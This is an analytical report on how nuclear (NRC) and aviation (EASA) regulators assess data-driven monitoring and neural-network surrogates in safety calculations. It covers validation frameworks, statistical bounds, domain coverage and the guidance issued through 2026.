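Nuclear engineers worked on data-driven monitoring long before the current interest in neural networks. Technicians traditionally recalibrate safety-related sensors by hand at every refuelling, which costs $900 to $2,000 per sensor. Fewer than 5% of the sensors need correction, according to the NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (NUREG/CR-6895, Volume 1, 2006).

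Online monitoring estimates what each sensor should read and tracks the residual, which is the difference between the actual reading and the estimate. If several sensors measure the same quantity, the estimate can be their average. Otherwise, a model predicts the reading from related sensors. One such model is an autoassociative neural network, which learns to reproduce its inputs through a narrow middle layer. This layer forces the network to use the relationships between sensors, so it can estimate a drifting sensor's correct reading from the others.

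When the residual exceeds a lower limit, technicians recalibrate the sensor at the next refuelling. Above a higher limit, operators must declare the sensor inoperable. The review calculates the higher limit by subtracting squares:

limit = √(D² − E²)

Here D is the drift and calibration error that the plant's safety settings allow, and E is the uncertainty of the estimate. With D = 2% and E = 1%, the limit is 1.73%. The full formula also subtracts a penalty for checking the sensor at only one operating point.

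This seems too generous, because if the residual is 1.73% and the estimate is wrong by 1%, the sensor could have drifted by 2.73%. Subtracting E directly gives a limit of 1%. The review also illustrates this stricter approach by requiring a 95/95 interval around the residual to stay within the limit.

In 1998 the Electric Power Research Institute asked the NRC to let plants use online monitoring to extend the interval between manual sensor calibrations from one fuel cycle to as much as eight years. At least one sensor in each redundant group would still be calibrated manually every cycle. NRC staff objected that monitoring does not test a sensor over its full range and relies on estimates less accurate than the reference values used in manual calibration. They also pointed out that the estimates are not traceable to measurement standards and that technicians would inspect the sensors less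 often.

In July 2000 the NRC accepted the general concept but endorsed no algorithm. It set 14 requirements for plants that wanted to use the concept. One was 95/95 confidence that a sensor with an acceptable residual has drifted no more than the safety settings allow. Another was that the algorithm must distinguish sensor drift from a real change in the plant, or the plant must have procedures to compensate if it cannot.

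By 2005 several US plants were trying such systems. At Palo Verde in Arizona, one detected a failed temperature sensor and a failed coolant-pump seal, but two detections are little evidence of reliability without the number of false alarms and missed faults. An American Nuclear Society article reports that, more than 18 years after the NRC's decision, no US utility had used the method to extend calibration intervals. It suggests that some of the conditions were too restrictive and costly to meet. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists the decision among earlier evaluations of machine learning that inform the NRC's approach to AI.

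### The record from Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a nuclear plant in England, ran online monitoring and manual calibration side by side. The *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021) reports how the two compared for pressure, level and flow sensors.

| Result | Share of all calibrations |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and manual calibration agreed | 81.8% |
| Monitoring flagged a sensor that needed no adjustment | 17.7% |
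| Monitoring missed a sensor that needed adjustment | about 0.5% |

The 0.5% is a share of all calibrations, not of the faulty sensors. If 10% of the sensors needed adjustment, as the evaluation reports for plants in general, monitoring missed about one faulty sensor in 20, and about two-thirds of its flags were false. If only 2% needed adjustment, it missed one in four. The published summary does not give the share of sensors that needed adjustment at Sizewell B, so readers cannot calculate the missed-alarm rate there.

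The method compares each sensor with the average of its group, so it cannot detect a drift that affects the whole group equally. The evaluation reports no evidence of such a drift at Sizewell B. As a precaution, plants must still calibrate at least one sensor in each group by hand at set intervals.

The NRC approved the method in August 2021. Its developer, AMS, reports that the Vogtle plant in Georgia was the first in the US to use the approved version. By May 2025, AMS had approvals for six reactor units and had applied for 11 more, but its announcement gives no error rates from these plants.

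### A leak in a simulated reactor

In *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring for Inservice Testing*, a July 2025 report from Idaho National Laboratory for the NRC, Godbole, Chen and colleagues used a neural network to estimate how fast coolant is leaking into a heat exchanger that protects the bearings of a reactor coolant pump. All the data came from nine runs of a plant simulator, covering three stages of the fuel cycle at three power levels each.

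For leaks of up to 5 gallons per minute, the networks had root-mean-square errors of 0.023 to 0.029 gallons per minute, compared with 0.085 to 0.114 for linear regression. For leaks of up to 50 gallons per minute, the networks' errors were 0.17 to 0.24. Errors were largest when the leak rate changed quickly.

These figures are weak evidence about a real plant. Godbole and colleagues trained a separate network for each stage of the fuel cycle, with three simulator runs per stage. The test results cover all three power levels, so the test data must include time steps from the same runs as the training data. The test error is probably too low, as with any transient split this way.

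One of the 53 inputs also appears to reveal the correct prediction. It is an internal simulator variable that a real plant does not have, described in the paper as a flag for the leak in one of the pumps. The paper's analysis repeatedly ranks it among the strongest influences on the prediction.

With random errors of 10% in every input, the networks' root-mean-square error for the smaller leaks rose only to between 0.035 and 0.040 gallons per minute. But the input errors were independent, while a drifting sensor is wrong in the same direction for months.

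Godbole and colleagues conclude that such monitoring can distinguish normal fluctuations from early degradation with quantified confidence. Each run began with only ten minutes of leak-free operation, and the 90 minutes from all runs combined are far too few to measure how often the network would raise a false alarm in a year.

### A short public record

A digital twin is a model of one particular plant or machine, kept up to date with measurements. Developers often use a surrogate to make it fast enough. No surrogate-based twin in regular service in a plant, pipeline or aircraft appears to have a public record of its errors over time, including false alarms and failures. Sizewell B has the closest thing to such a record, but the method used there averages sensor readings and does not use a neural network.

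Even a long record without accidents would provide little evidence about how a surrogate performs in rare conditions. Suppose a surrogate makes hourly predictions for ten years without a harmful error. If the 87,600 predictions were independent, engineers could be 95% confident that the harmful-error rate was below about 1 in 29,000. But neighbouring hours are very similar, so the predictions are not independent, and nearly all of them are made during normal operation, so they reveal little about rare conditions.

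If an accident happens at a plant once in 1,000 years on average, a ten-year record has only about a 1% chance of including it. A surrogate that fails in every such accident would therefore have about a 99% chance of running for ten years without such a failure. Even with 100 similar plants running for ten years, there would be a 37% chance that none of them had the accident.

The National Academies conclude that current machine-learning components do not meet safety-critical standards, partly because their statistical assumptions give little weight to rare events. The Academies recommend measuring performance separately in each operating scenario.

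The NRC evaluation deals with a similar problem in sensor monitoring. During normal operation, a sensor may never reach the value at which it should trigger a safety system, so years of good readings do not show that it would be accurate at that value. If a plant cannot justify the sensor's accuracy over that part of its range, it must leave the sensor out of the monitoring programme and keep calibrating it by hand.

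## What nuclear regulators ask for

No NRC regulation deals specifically with neural-network surrogates. An applicant who wanted to use one in a licensing calculation would go through the review the NRC designed for simulation codes and fitted formulas.

### How an accident calculation earns approval

The NRC reviews a whole evaluation model rather than a single code. In its *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), an evaluation model includes the computer programs, assumptions, input values and procedure for handling inputs and outputs. A surrogate that replaces any of the programs would become part of the evaluation model.

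Developers can follow Regulatory Guide 1.203, and NRC staff use a matching chapter of their review plan. Both are guidance, so an applicant may justify a different approach. The NRC (2006) advised staff, in the notice that introduced the guide, to start a review whenever an applicant proposes an unapproved model. Developers of new reactors still use the guide's process. TerraPower followed it to analyze accidents in its Natrium reactor, according to the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation of NAT-9390*, and X-energy based its plans for the gas-cooled Xe-100 on it.

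The guide has 20 steps in four elements: requirements, experimental data, model development, and assessment. The table divides the assessment into three parts. The table's last column is an inference, because the NRC wrote the guide for conventional codes.

| Steps | What developers do | What a surrogate would add |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, requirements | Specify the plant, the accident and the quantities to judge, then rank the physical phenomena by importance | A stated role and tolerance, and inputs that capture every important phenomenon |
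| 5–9, experimental data | Analyse scaling, gather experiments and estimate their uncertainty | A record of which experiments influenced the training |
| 10–12, model development | Plan and assemble the codes and the fitted formulas they need | Control over versions of the data, network settings and random seeds |
| 13–15, individual formulas | Check each formula's origin, range, accuracy and scaling | Errors on held-out experiments and distance from the training data |
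| 16–19, whole model | Check the equations, the numerical methods and predictions of whole-system tests | Errors over complete transients, with the surrogate running inside the codes |
| 20, uncertainty | Determine the biases and uncertainties | A bound on S − C, combined with the code's own uncertainty |

Some of the NRC's review criteria would be hard for a neural network to meet. Applicants must run the assessments with the frozen version they submit, because even small changes can have unintended effects. When an applicant changes an approved model, reviewers may look only at the new material if nothing in it invalidates the earlier approval. This is easy to apply when a developer corrects one formula, but retraining a network can change every prediction slightly, leaving no unchanged part that reviewers can skip.

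The documentation must also let a qualified engineer understand the code without asking its developers. A list of 10,000 weights would not help much, so the developers would have to explain the network by describing its training data, training procedure and tests.

Applicants must also compare predictions with measurements of all the important variables, to show that a good prediction of one does not come from errors that cancel out. If a network that predicts only peak cladding temperature replaces a code that also calculates pressure, flow and water level, reviewers have only one variable to compare and lose much of their ability to detect such errors.

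### Scaling and the older method

Regulatory Guide 1.203 grew out of the code scaling, applicability and uncertainty method (CSAU), which the NRC published in 1989. Scaling matters because test facilities are smaller than reactors. A vessel with the same shape as the reactor's but a hundredth of the volume has about 4.6 times as much wall area per litre of water, so heat stored in the walls affects the water more than it would in the reactor.

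Small-scale tests may not reproduce how a full-size reactor behaves, so developers identify the dimensionless ratios that control each important phenomenon and check how closely the test's values match the reactor's. A network trained on small-scale tests has the same problem, even if the reactor's pressure and temperature are well inside its training range.

CSAU propagated uncertainty through a fast approximation of the code, so nuclear analysts have used surrogates in this role before.

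*Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (2020) criticises CSAU and its successor for leaving expert judgment implicit. Analysts have to rank phenomena, decide which data apply and choose measures of error, and an outsider may not be able to follow their reasons. Surrogates would require more such choices, including the training ranges and the network's design.

### Conservative or realistic calculations

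An emergency-cooling analysis can be conservative or realistic. For a conservative analysis, applicants follow the modelling rules in Appendix K of the NRC's reactor regulations and do not have to determine the simulation code's uncertainty. They must determine it for a realistic analysis, which is known as best-estimate-plus-uncertainty analysis.

In a conservative analysis, an unbiased surrogate would lose some of the required conservatism wherever it predicts a lower temperature than the code it approximates. Engineers could restore that conservatism by adding a one-sided allowance to the predictions, as Ducoffe and colleagues did with braking distances. A network could not simply replace a model that Appendix K prescribes.

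In a realistic analysis, the surrogate's error adds to the other uncertainties, and the NRC requires the combined uncertainty to be smaller than the design margin. If engineers add a 95/95 bound on the surrogate's outputs to a separate 95/95 bound on its error, the sum guarantees only 90% coverage with 90% confidence, because either bound can fail.

To restore 95/95, analysts could take the 96th percentile of the surrogate's outputs, which a million surrogate runs would determine almost exactly. They would then need an error bound that covers 99% of cases with 95% confidence. By Wilks' formula, finding that bound takes 299 fresh runs of the code, in addition to the training runs. Applying the formula directly to the code's outputs takes only 59 runs.

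A surrogate therefore doesn't reduce the number of code runs needed for a single 95/95 bound, but it can save runs if engineers reuse it for many analyses and the error bound still applies to the new cases. It may also give a tighter bound if its errors are small, since Wilks' formula usually overestimates the value.

The list of accidents that applicants must analyse may also change. Under current rules, applicants must assume that a pipe breaks, even if design features make a break less likely. Morgan Lewis' *Proposed Guidance for Evaluating LOCAs Encourages Early Adopters of New Approaches* (2025) describes draft guidance that would let NRC staff treat breaks at certain locations as beyond-design-basis accidents. This could narrow the range of cases a surrogate has to cover, but engineers would still have to show that the surrogate is accurate for those cases.

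### Screening cases and replacing formulas

A surrogate would need less evidence if engineers used it only to choose which cases to run in the approved code, because the code would still calculate every result in the application. The remaining risk is that the surrogate underestimates the worst case and engineers leave that case out, so they would also need to run the code on a random sample of the cases they rejected.

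A network could also replace one fitted formula inside an approved code. The conservation equations for mass, momentum and energy have more unknowns than they can determine, so codes need extra formulas called closure relationships. The NRC warns reviewers that these formulas are often valid over a much narrower range than the conservation equations. Critical heat flux models are also fitted formulas of limited range, and NRC staff have written a detailed framework for judging them.

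### A framework for critical heat flux models

*Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models* (Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues, 2019) draws on 40 years of NRC reviews. The NRC issued it as NUREG/KM-0013, a draft for public comment, and still listed it as a draft when it last updated the document's web page in March 2021.

Kaizer and colleagues define credibility as a yes-or-no judgment about whether people can trust a model for its intended purpose. They divide the goal of credibility into subgoals that are each necessary and together sufficient. Their example is the claim that a bridge is safe to drive over, which requires that the bridge can bear the car's weight and that no natural disaster happens during the crossing. The driver of an oversized load needs much more evidence for this claim than a commuter does.

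For critical heat flux, the three main subgoals concern the quality of the experiments, how developers built the model and how its error was measured. These divide into 34 base goals, each with a ranked list of possible evidence. The table shows seven of the base goals and the level of evidence that NRC staff have most often accepted for each, with level 1 the weakest.

| Base goal | Number of levels | Usually accepted | Evidence at that level |
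|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the necessary inputs | 3 | 2 | Inputs commonly used in earlier models |
| Developers identify the validation data | 3 | 3 | Data independent of the training data |
| The application domain has a mathematical definition | 3 | 1 | A minimum and maximum for each input |
| Developers understand the expected domain | 4 | 2 | Plots of every pair of inputs |
| Developers justify sparse regions | 5 | 3 | A reason for using the model in each sparse region where they expect to need it |
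| The model stays within its application domain | 4 | 3 or 4 | The program reports an error outside the domain, and at level 4 it also stops |
| Developers look for unsafe subregions | 3 | 1, more recently 2 | Plots of error against each input, and at level 2 a search over up to three inputs at once |

Regulatory staff often accept less than the highest level, partly because nobody knows how to reach it for some goals. For example, no theory derives all the necessary inputs for critical heat flux from first principles.

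The framework does not exclude neural networks. Kaizer and colleagues treat every critical heat flux model as data-driven and give it no credit for physical insight beyond what validation demonstrates. They write that, in the extreme case, developers could guess a model's coefficients and still have an acceptable model if they properly quantified its uncertainty.

### Training data and independent tests

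Kaizer and colleagues distinguish "training data", the measurements used to fit the model, from "validation data", the measurements used to quantify its error. "Validation" has its engineering meaning here because the data are physical measurements.

Developers have sometimes used the same measurements for training and validation. Kaizer and colleagues estimate that this can affect the uncertainty by 2 to 3% even for well-formed models. The effect could be much larger for a network with more weights than measurements, because it may fit its training data almost perfectly. Regulatory staff have most commonly accepted a split of 70/30 or 80/20 between training and validation data. For a network, holding back whole experiments for validation would give stronger evidence than a random split.

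The framework also asks developers to check for groups with larger errors that an overall average would hide. For pressurised water reactors, they should compare errors across heating profiles, and between channels with and without an unheated guide tube. If the groups differ, the worst group determines the model's uncertainty. Developers should limit the number of comparisons, because with 14 tests at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of finding at least one false difference is over 50%.

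The measured uncertainty then sets the lowest acceptable DNBR. Let μ be the mean ratio of measured to predicted critical heat flux and σ its standard deviation. For normally distributed ratios, the limit is

DNBR limit = 1 / (μ − kσ)

where k comes from statistical tables and makes the result a 95/95 bound. With 100 tests, k is about 1.93. If μ is 1.00 and σ is 0.06, the limit is 1.131, which developers would usually round up to 1.14.

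The rod-bundle study by Furlong and colleagues shows how far a general-purpose network is from such a limit. Their best hybrid had a median error of about 15.5%. If its errors were normally distributed around zero, the standard deviation would be about 23% of the measured value, and the 95/95 limit would be about 1.39. Fuel with a limit of 1.14 could run at a heat flux about 22% higher than fuel with that limit.

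### Two kinds of domain

The application domain is the set of inputs on which the program allows the model to run. It is usually a box, with a minimum and maximum for each input, because a computer can easily check those limits. The expected domain is the smaller region that engineers expect to need, which one engineer described as a "hyper-jelly bean".

A box can include large regions without data, as with min-max coverage in the rod-bundle study. A model might predict a negative heat flux there. Its developers tend to know where these regions are, but a new user may not.

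Plotting every pair of inputs, which takes ten plots for five inputs, reveals some of these gaps, but gaps that involve three or more inputs can remain hidden. In 2019 Kaizer and colleagues knew of no method that considered all the inputs at once. Under their highest level of evidence, the domain would include only points within a maximum distance of the validation data.

The nearest-neighbour distances in the rod-bundle study come close to this, although Furlong and colleagues measured them from the training data. The distances also depend on how engineers scale the inputs, because a millimetre of diameter and a megapascal of pressure have no obvious common scale.

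### Where a network could fail the framework

The model's predictions should change smoothly and follow known physical trends. The benchmark's example network would have difficulty meeting this requirement because its predictions vary erratically with tube diameter. Tree-based models would too, because their predictions jump from one constant value to another.

For pressurised water reactors, the program that calculates flow between the rods counts as part of the critical heat flux model. Developers must revalidate the model if they change that program or its options. The strong effect of the mixing coefficient in the rod-bundle study supports this rule.

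Kaizer and colleagues also report recent evidence that the distance from the start of boiling is a better input than heated length, the input most of the benchmark's models used.

None of the 34 goals specifically covers how much a model changes when retrained with a different random seed. This gap matters less for a conventional formula with a few coefficients than for a neural network. For a network, reviewers would probably want to see results from repeated training, even though the final safety calculation would use one frozen version.

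### Extending the framework to machine learning

Joshua Kaizer also chairs VVUQ 70, the ASME subcommittee on verification, validation and uncertainty quantification for machine-learning models. Kaizer's *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* proposes a framework for models that predict physical quantities, including most engineering surrogates.

Most existing frameworks rely on experience and expert judgment, so they may miss kinds of error that nobody has encountered. Kaizer instead starts from axioms, statements that must be true of any credible model, and asks whether developers can reasonably demonstrate each one. The framework treats physics-based models as a special case of data-driven models in which engineers know more than the current data show, so the same tests could apply to a simulation code and to the network that replaces it.

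This approach could stop developers from avoiding difficult questions by calling a model "physics-based". But an incomplete set of axioms could miss errors, just as an experience-based checklist can. Kaizer's abstract does not list the axioms, so developers cannot apply the approach from the abstract alone.

The subcommittee is still active (ASME's *In-Person Committee Meeting Schedule* lists a VVUQ 70 meeting in May 2026), but ASME does not appear to have published the framework as a standard.

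### The gap assessment

In June 2023 the NRC began to examine whether its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides could accommodate AI. According to the NRC, the resulting report, published in October 2024, found the existing framework "generally sufficient", though more guidance might help in some areas.

The report identified potential gaps in 71 guides, roughly one in seven. Dennis lists eight categories of gap, of which special computations and software for critical applications are the most relevant to surrogates. The Southwest Research Institute, which carried out the assessment, recommended guidance on data quality, tests that cover rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing and documentation of computations. It also found that existing AI standards from professional societies did not readily fill the gaps.

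These findings are compatible because a general rule that an analysis must account for uncertainty applies to a neural network as well as to a simulation code, but does not specify how many test cases to run, how to handle random seeds or when retraining requires a new review. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether an application is complete.

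In September 2025 an NRC working group compared nine ways to respond. It preferred technical reports, research letters, interim staff guidance, desk guides for staff and a single general regulatory guide on AI. It considered it less desirable to revise the existing guides one by one, rely on industry standards, leave everything unchanged or start a new rulemaking. The group recommended choosing the form of guidance that suits each subject area, starting with areas where AI will soon affect regulated work.

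Its examples of such areas were online monitoring and cybersecurity, and did not include surrogates for accident analysis. Until more specific guidance exists, applicants can meet NRC staff before applying and share draft reports. Dennis says this has already proved useful.

### What followed in 2026

At a symposium in March 2026, researchers from Argonne and Sandia national laboratories and the NRC presented a draft report on a tabletop exercise. The NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists an earlier presentation of the project, which dealt with machine learning for monitoring equipment condition. The exercise may help answer questions about data and testing, but it doesn't set an acceptable error for a surrogate in accident analysis.

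The NRC's seventh AI workshop, held on September 15, 2026, covered the agency's own uses of AI and progress on regulatory and technical questions, according to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page. The NRC's pages now use "super intelligence" to mean AI, following an executive order of September 29. No guidance specific to surrogates appears to have followed the workshop.

In July 2026 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed one proposal in what it called a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations. The proposal would adjust requirements to the different risks of large reactors, small modular reactors and microreactors. Some current requirements for evaluation models may therefore change.

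### Other regulators and the first approval

In September 2024 the US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a set of joint principles for the safe and secure use of AI in general. The US regulator, the NRC, is also working with France's nuclear safety authority and the German organisation GRS on a project about software that analyses text, such as reports of plant events. The International Atomic Energy Agency hosts technical exchanges on AI. None of these organisations appears to have issued a position specific to neural-network surrogates.

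There is no public record of any nuclear regulator approving a neural-network surrogate for a licensing calculation. Reactor vendors keep many details of their methods confidential, so an approval could exist but be hard to find. The sensor-monitoring method that the NRC approved in 2021 does not use a neural network.

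## What aviation authorities ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than the NRC by writing objectives for machine learning that include a short section on surrogates. Most of this material is still guidance or proposals, so applicants have to agree on the details with the authority for each project.

### Why the software rules fit poorly

Developers of airborne software normally follow the standard DO-178C, which requires them to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to tests of that code. The amount of evidence required depends on the development assurance level, which ranges from E, for failures with no effect on safety, to A, for failures that could be catastrophic.

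The code that runs a network is a short series of multiplications and additions, so it passes this kind of review easily. A few test inputs may execute every line. But the same code can run both an accurate braking-distance network and a dangerous one, because they differ only in their weights. No engineer wrote those weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement such as "never underestimate the distance on a wet runway".

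Christensen and colleagues describe another mismatch between aviation standards, which divide development into documented stages with a review at each, and machine-learning teams, who move back and forth between data, training and testing. They cite projects that fitted neural networks into the conventional process up to level C, including one that classifies runway signs, but conclude that higher levels need methods specific to AI.

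EUROCAE, which writes European avionics standards, analysed these gaps in *ER-022* (2021). EASA's response at the time was to move the emphasis from the code to the data and the training (Aviation Today, *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback*, 2021). EASA calls this "learning assurance".

A surrogate is an easier case than a network that recognises runways in camera images, because its reference model gives the required output for any input. If the reference model is a decision table, the table can serve as the complete specification.

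### On board or in the design office

The rules for a surrogate depend on where engineers use it. Surrogates are subject to all the learning-assurance objectives in Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). A network installed on an aircraft must also meet the usual standards for airborne software and hardware.

A surrogate used only on the ground may count as a tool, and tools sometimes need their own qualification. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) explains that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on unverified outputs, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

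| Use | Example | What EASA expects |
|---|---|---|
| On board | Braking-distance warnings | Learning assurance plus airborne software and hardware standards |
| In place of the reference model in a certification analysis | Fuel-tank flammability | Learning assurance, accuracy that matches the reference model's credibility or compensation for the shortfall, and probably tool qualification |
| In a design search, with the reference model supplying the final results | Optimising a fuselage panel | Possibly no tool qualification, if engineers verify every output they rely on |

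The last row does not cover screening, because engineers would still rely on the surrogate for every case they left out.

The concept paper adds two objectives for surrogates. Under SU-01, applicants record how accurate the reference model is, and under SU-02, they identify and reduce the uncertainty the surrogate adds. SU-01 is particularly important because EASA lets applicants test a surrogate entirely on data from the reference model, whereas other networks should ideally be tested on real data. Such tests measure only S − C, the difference between the surrogate and the reference model, so applicants need evidence about the reference model to assess the rest of the error.

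### From a V to a W

Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA's W-shaped process adds another V for the data and training:

1. Write the requirements and define the operational design domain.
2. Collect and prepare the data, and split them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Choose the type of network and the training method, and set acceptable levels of error, stability and robustness.
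4. Train the network and tune it on the validation data.
5. Verify the trained network on the test data.
6. Convert the network for the aircraft's computer and verify it again there.
7. Check that the verification covered every requirement and the whole domain.

Steps 5 and 6 are separate because conversion can change the outputs, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits. If a network fails step 5 and engineers retrain it, they may need a new test set.

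EASA does not currently accept networks that keep learning in service. This rules out automatic retraining, which could train a surrogate to reproduce the errors of a drifting sensor.

### The domain and its data

EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of the part that contains the network. The ODD lists the network's operating parameters and their ranges, and the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. For a network that predicts braking distance, ice would be a valid runway condition only at low temperatures.

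Applicants also set requirements for the data's accuracy, origin, traceability and independence. Two further requirements, completeness and representativeness, can conflict. A complete data set has examples throughout the domain, while a representative one has them in the proportions expected in service. If one landing in 1,000 is on ice, a representative sample of 10,000 landings contains about ten such landings, too few to cover the possible speeds and weights. Engineers can avoid the conflict by keeping a random sample for statistical claims and a separate set that fills the gaps.

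In service, the system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the range and distribution defined by the operational design domain (ODD). A change in distribution can be detected only over many flights.

### LM-04 and the size of its bounds

Objective LM-04 asks applicants to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". Let G be the gap between a network's error on the training data and its expected error in operation. For a chosen tolerance ε and a small probability δ, the bound has the form

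P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

The probability is over the possible training sets. EASA gives an example from learning theory:

G < √[(d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training cases and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how many different patterns the chosen type of network can fit.

Ducoffe's braking-distance study used 544,000 training cases. The error can be defined as the share of landings for which the prediction misses by more than some tolerance. With δ = 0.05 and d = 10,000, which is probably low for a network with 10,000 weights, the formula gives a gap of 0.29. Even if every training prediction were within the tolerance, the guarantee would still allow predictions for 29% of landings to fall outside it. Reducing this to 1% would take about 1.2 billion training cases.

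EASA acknowledges in its concept paper that the bounds for large models such as neural networks are often too large unless applicants have an unreasonable amount of training data. In the meantime, it accepts bounds that come from testing and do not depend on the network's complexity. For example, if none of 181,000 independent test cases exceeds the tolerance, the rate of exceeding it is below about 1 in 60,000 with 95% confidence.

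EASA says the drawback of this approach is that it needs a large test set. Engineers can add test cases for a surrogate just by running the reference model more times, so LM-04 is much easier to meet for a surrogate than for a network that learns from flight data.

Objective LM-14 then requires applicants to verify the bound on the test data. This check would be circular if the bound came from those same data, so engineers should derive the bound from one random sample and check it on another.

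### Stability and robustness

The concept paper uses "stability" for two properties. Under LM-11, applicants analyse how the trained network changes when they alter the training data, the random starting weights or the training settings. Under LM-12, they analyse how the trained network's output changes when its inputs fluctuate, for example because of sensor noise.

LM-12 covers the whole operational design domain (ODD), including edge cases, so local proofs like those for the Airbus stress surrogate would meet only a small part of it. LM-13 concerns robustness under adverse conditions, including inputs outside the ODD and inputs deliberately chosen to make the network fail. EASA considers formal methods promising for LM-13 but currently limited to local evaluations.

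Under LM-16, applicants confirm that they have evaluated performance across all pairs of ODD parameters. This check, like the NRC's plots of paired inputs, can miss a gap that involves three parameters at once.

### Proving that the tests cover the domain

To check that a data set is complete, EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and counting the data points in each. It does not specify how large the boxes should be or how many points each should contain. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

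*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to reduce that number. Engineers first merge related parameters where this hides no important difference. They then work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other, remove combinations that are impossible or harmless, and divide the rest into boxes. Coverage is complete when every box contains at least one tested case.

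They applied the method to VerticalCAS, the simplified system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its five variables give

100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 boxes

for relative altitude, the two aircraft's vertical rates, the time to closest approach and the previous advisory. Fixing the other aircraft's vertical rate and ignoring the previous advisory left 192,000 boxes. Two further rules reduced these to 76,416:

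- Leave out altitude differences too large to close in the time available. At the maximum vertical rate of 3,200 feet per minute, this matters only in the last 26 seconds.
- Leave out encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

An existing data set of 1.97 million rows covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 boxes, or 2.62%. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had not designed the data to cover the domain, but it shows that the size of a data set is a poor measure of its coverage. The method's most practical output is a list of the empty boxes, which engineers can turn into new test cases.

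Stefani and colleagues write that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination, but this is doubtful. The simplified vertical system uses nine networks, one for each previous advisory. If the count ignores the previous advisory, a box can count as covered even if eight of the nine networks have never been tested there. Including it would raise the total from 76,416 to 687,744.

The rule about aircraft moving apart is also risky, and it accounts for most of the 60% reduction. Those encounters are harmless only if the system does not change the aircraft's flight path. Bak and Tran found a case in the horizontal system in which the network turned an aircraft back into danger when it was already moving clear. The rule would exclude tests for the same fault in the vertical system.

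Even complete coverage would not show that the advice is right. Stefani and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient, because one test in a box shows only that someone tested that region.

Methods for assessing representativeness are even less developed. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes an earlier demonstration that used a single significance test on one simple feature. That demonstration does not show how to measure representativeness across many parameters.

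### Evidence for a braking-distance surrogate

Suppose a manufacturer wants to install a network that predicts braking distance from landing speed, weight, wind, runway slope, altitude and surface condition. It warns the crew when the runway looks too short, and the crew decides what to do. EASA would probably class this as Level 1 (assistance to a human). The table lists evidence that could meet the main objectives.

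| Objective | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| DA-03, domain | A range for each input, and a list of impossible combinations |
| DM-07 and DM-08, data | Test cases throughout the domain, plus a random sample with realistic frequencies |
| SU-01, reference model | Comparisons of the reference model with measured landings |
| SU-02, added uncertainty | An allowance for surrogate error, such as Ducoffe's upward shift |
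| LM-04 and LM-14, generalisation | A limit on the rate of underestimates from one random sample, checked on another |
| LM-10, requirements | Tests or proofs that the predicted distance never falls as landing speed rises |
| LM-11, stability of training | Results from other random seeds and training samples |
| LM-12, stability of the network | Limits on the effect of sensor noise throughout the domain |
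| LM-13, robustness | Extreme landings, inputs outside the domain and deliberate searches for failures |
| IMP-06 and IMP-08, installed network | The same tests on the aircraft's computer, and a check that conversion preserved the network's properties |
| EXP-05, monitoring | Software that detects inputs outside the domain |

Completeness looks achievable here. With 20 divisions for speed, ten each for weight, wind and altitude, five for slope and six for surface condition, the domain has 600,000 boxes. A random sample of 181,000 landings could fill at most about 30% of them, but running the reference model once in every box would take fewer runs than the 906,000 samples in Ducoffe's study.

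The generalisation bound is also achievable for moderate failure rates. But if the safety assessment required fewer than one underestimate in 10 million landings, engineers would need about 30 million random test cases with no underestimates. At one second per run, this would take one processor almost a year.

Stability throughout the domain is harder to prove. The limit has to allow for real physics, as with the Airbus stress surrogate, and engineers would have to prove that it holds over all six inputs. This may be possible for a small network, but EASA cannot yet cite an established method.

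A representative sample is hard to draw because nobody knows the exact mix of future landings. An airline that adds winter flights to northern airports changes the mix, even if every landing stays within the approved ranges. If ice is present in one landing in 1,000, a random sample of 181,000 landings would contain only about 181 icy ones. Even if the network underestimated none of them, the 95% limit on its rate of underestimation for icy landings would be about 1 in 60.

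SU-01 may be the hardest objective to meet with computing alone. More simulations cannot show how well the reference model predicts braking on slush, and test flights on slush-covered runways are expensive and hard to repeat.

### The proposal of November 2025

The concept paper is not binding. EASA can refer to it in documents for individual certification projects, but formal rules need a separate process. That process began on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

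The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, a general law that came into force in August 2024. It turns the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems into specifications for aviation. Those requirements are in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, and Article 108 links them to aviation law. If EASA adopts the specifications, applicants will have a common reference instead of terms set for each project. Until then, the NPA does not change what an applicant must do.

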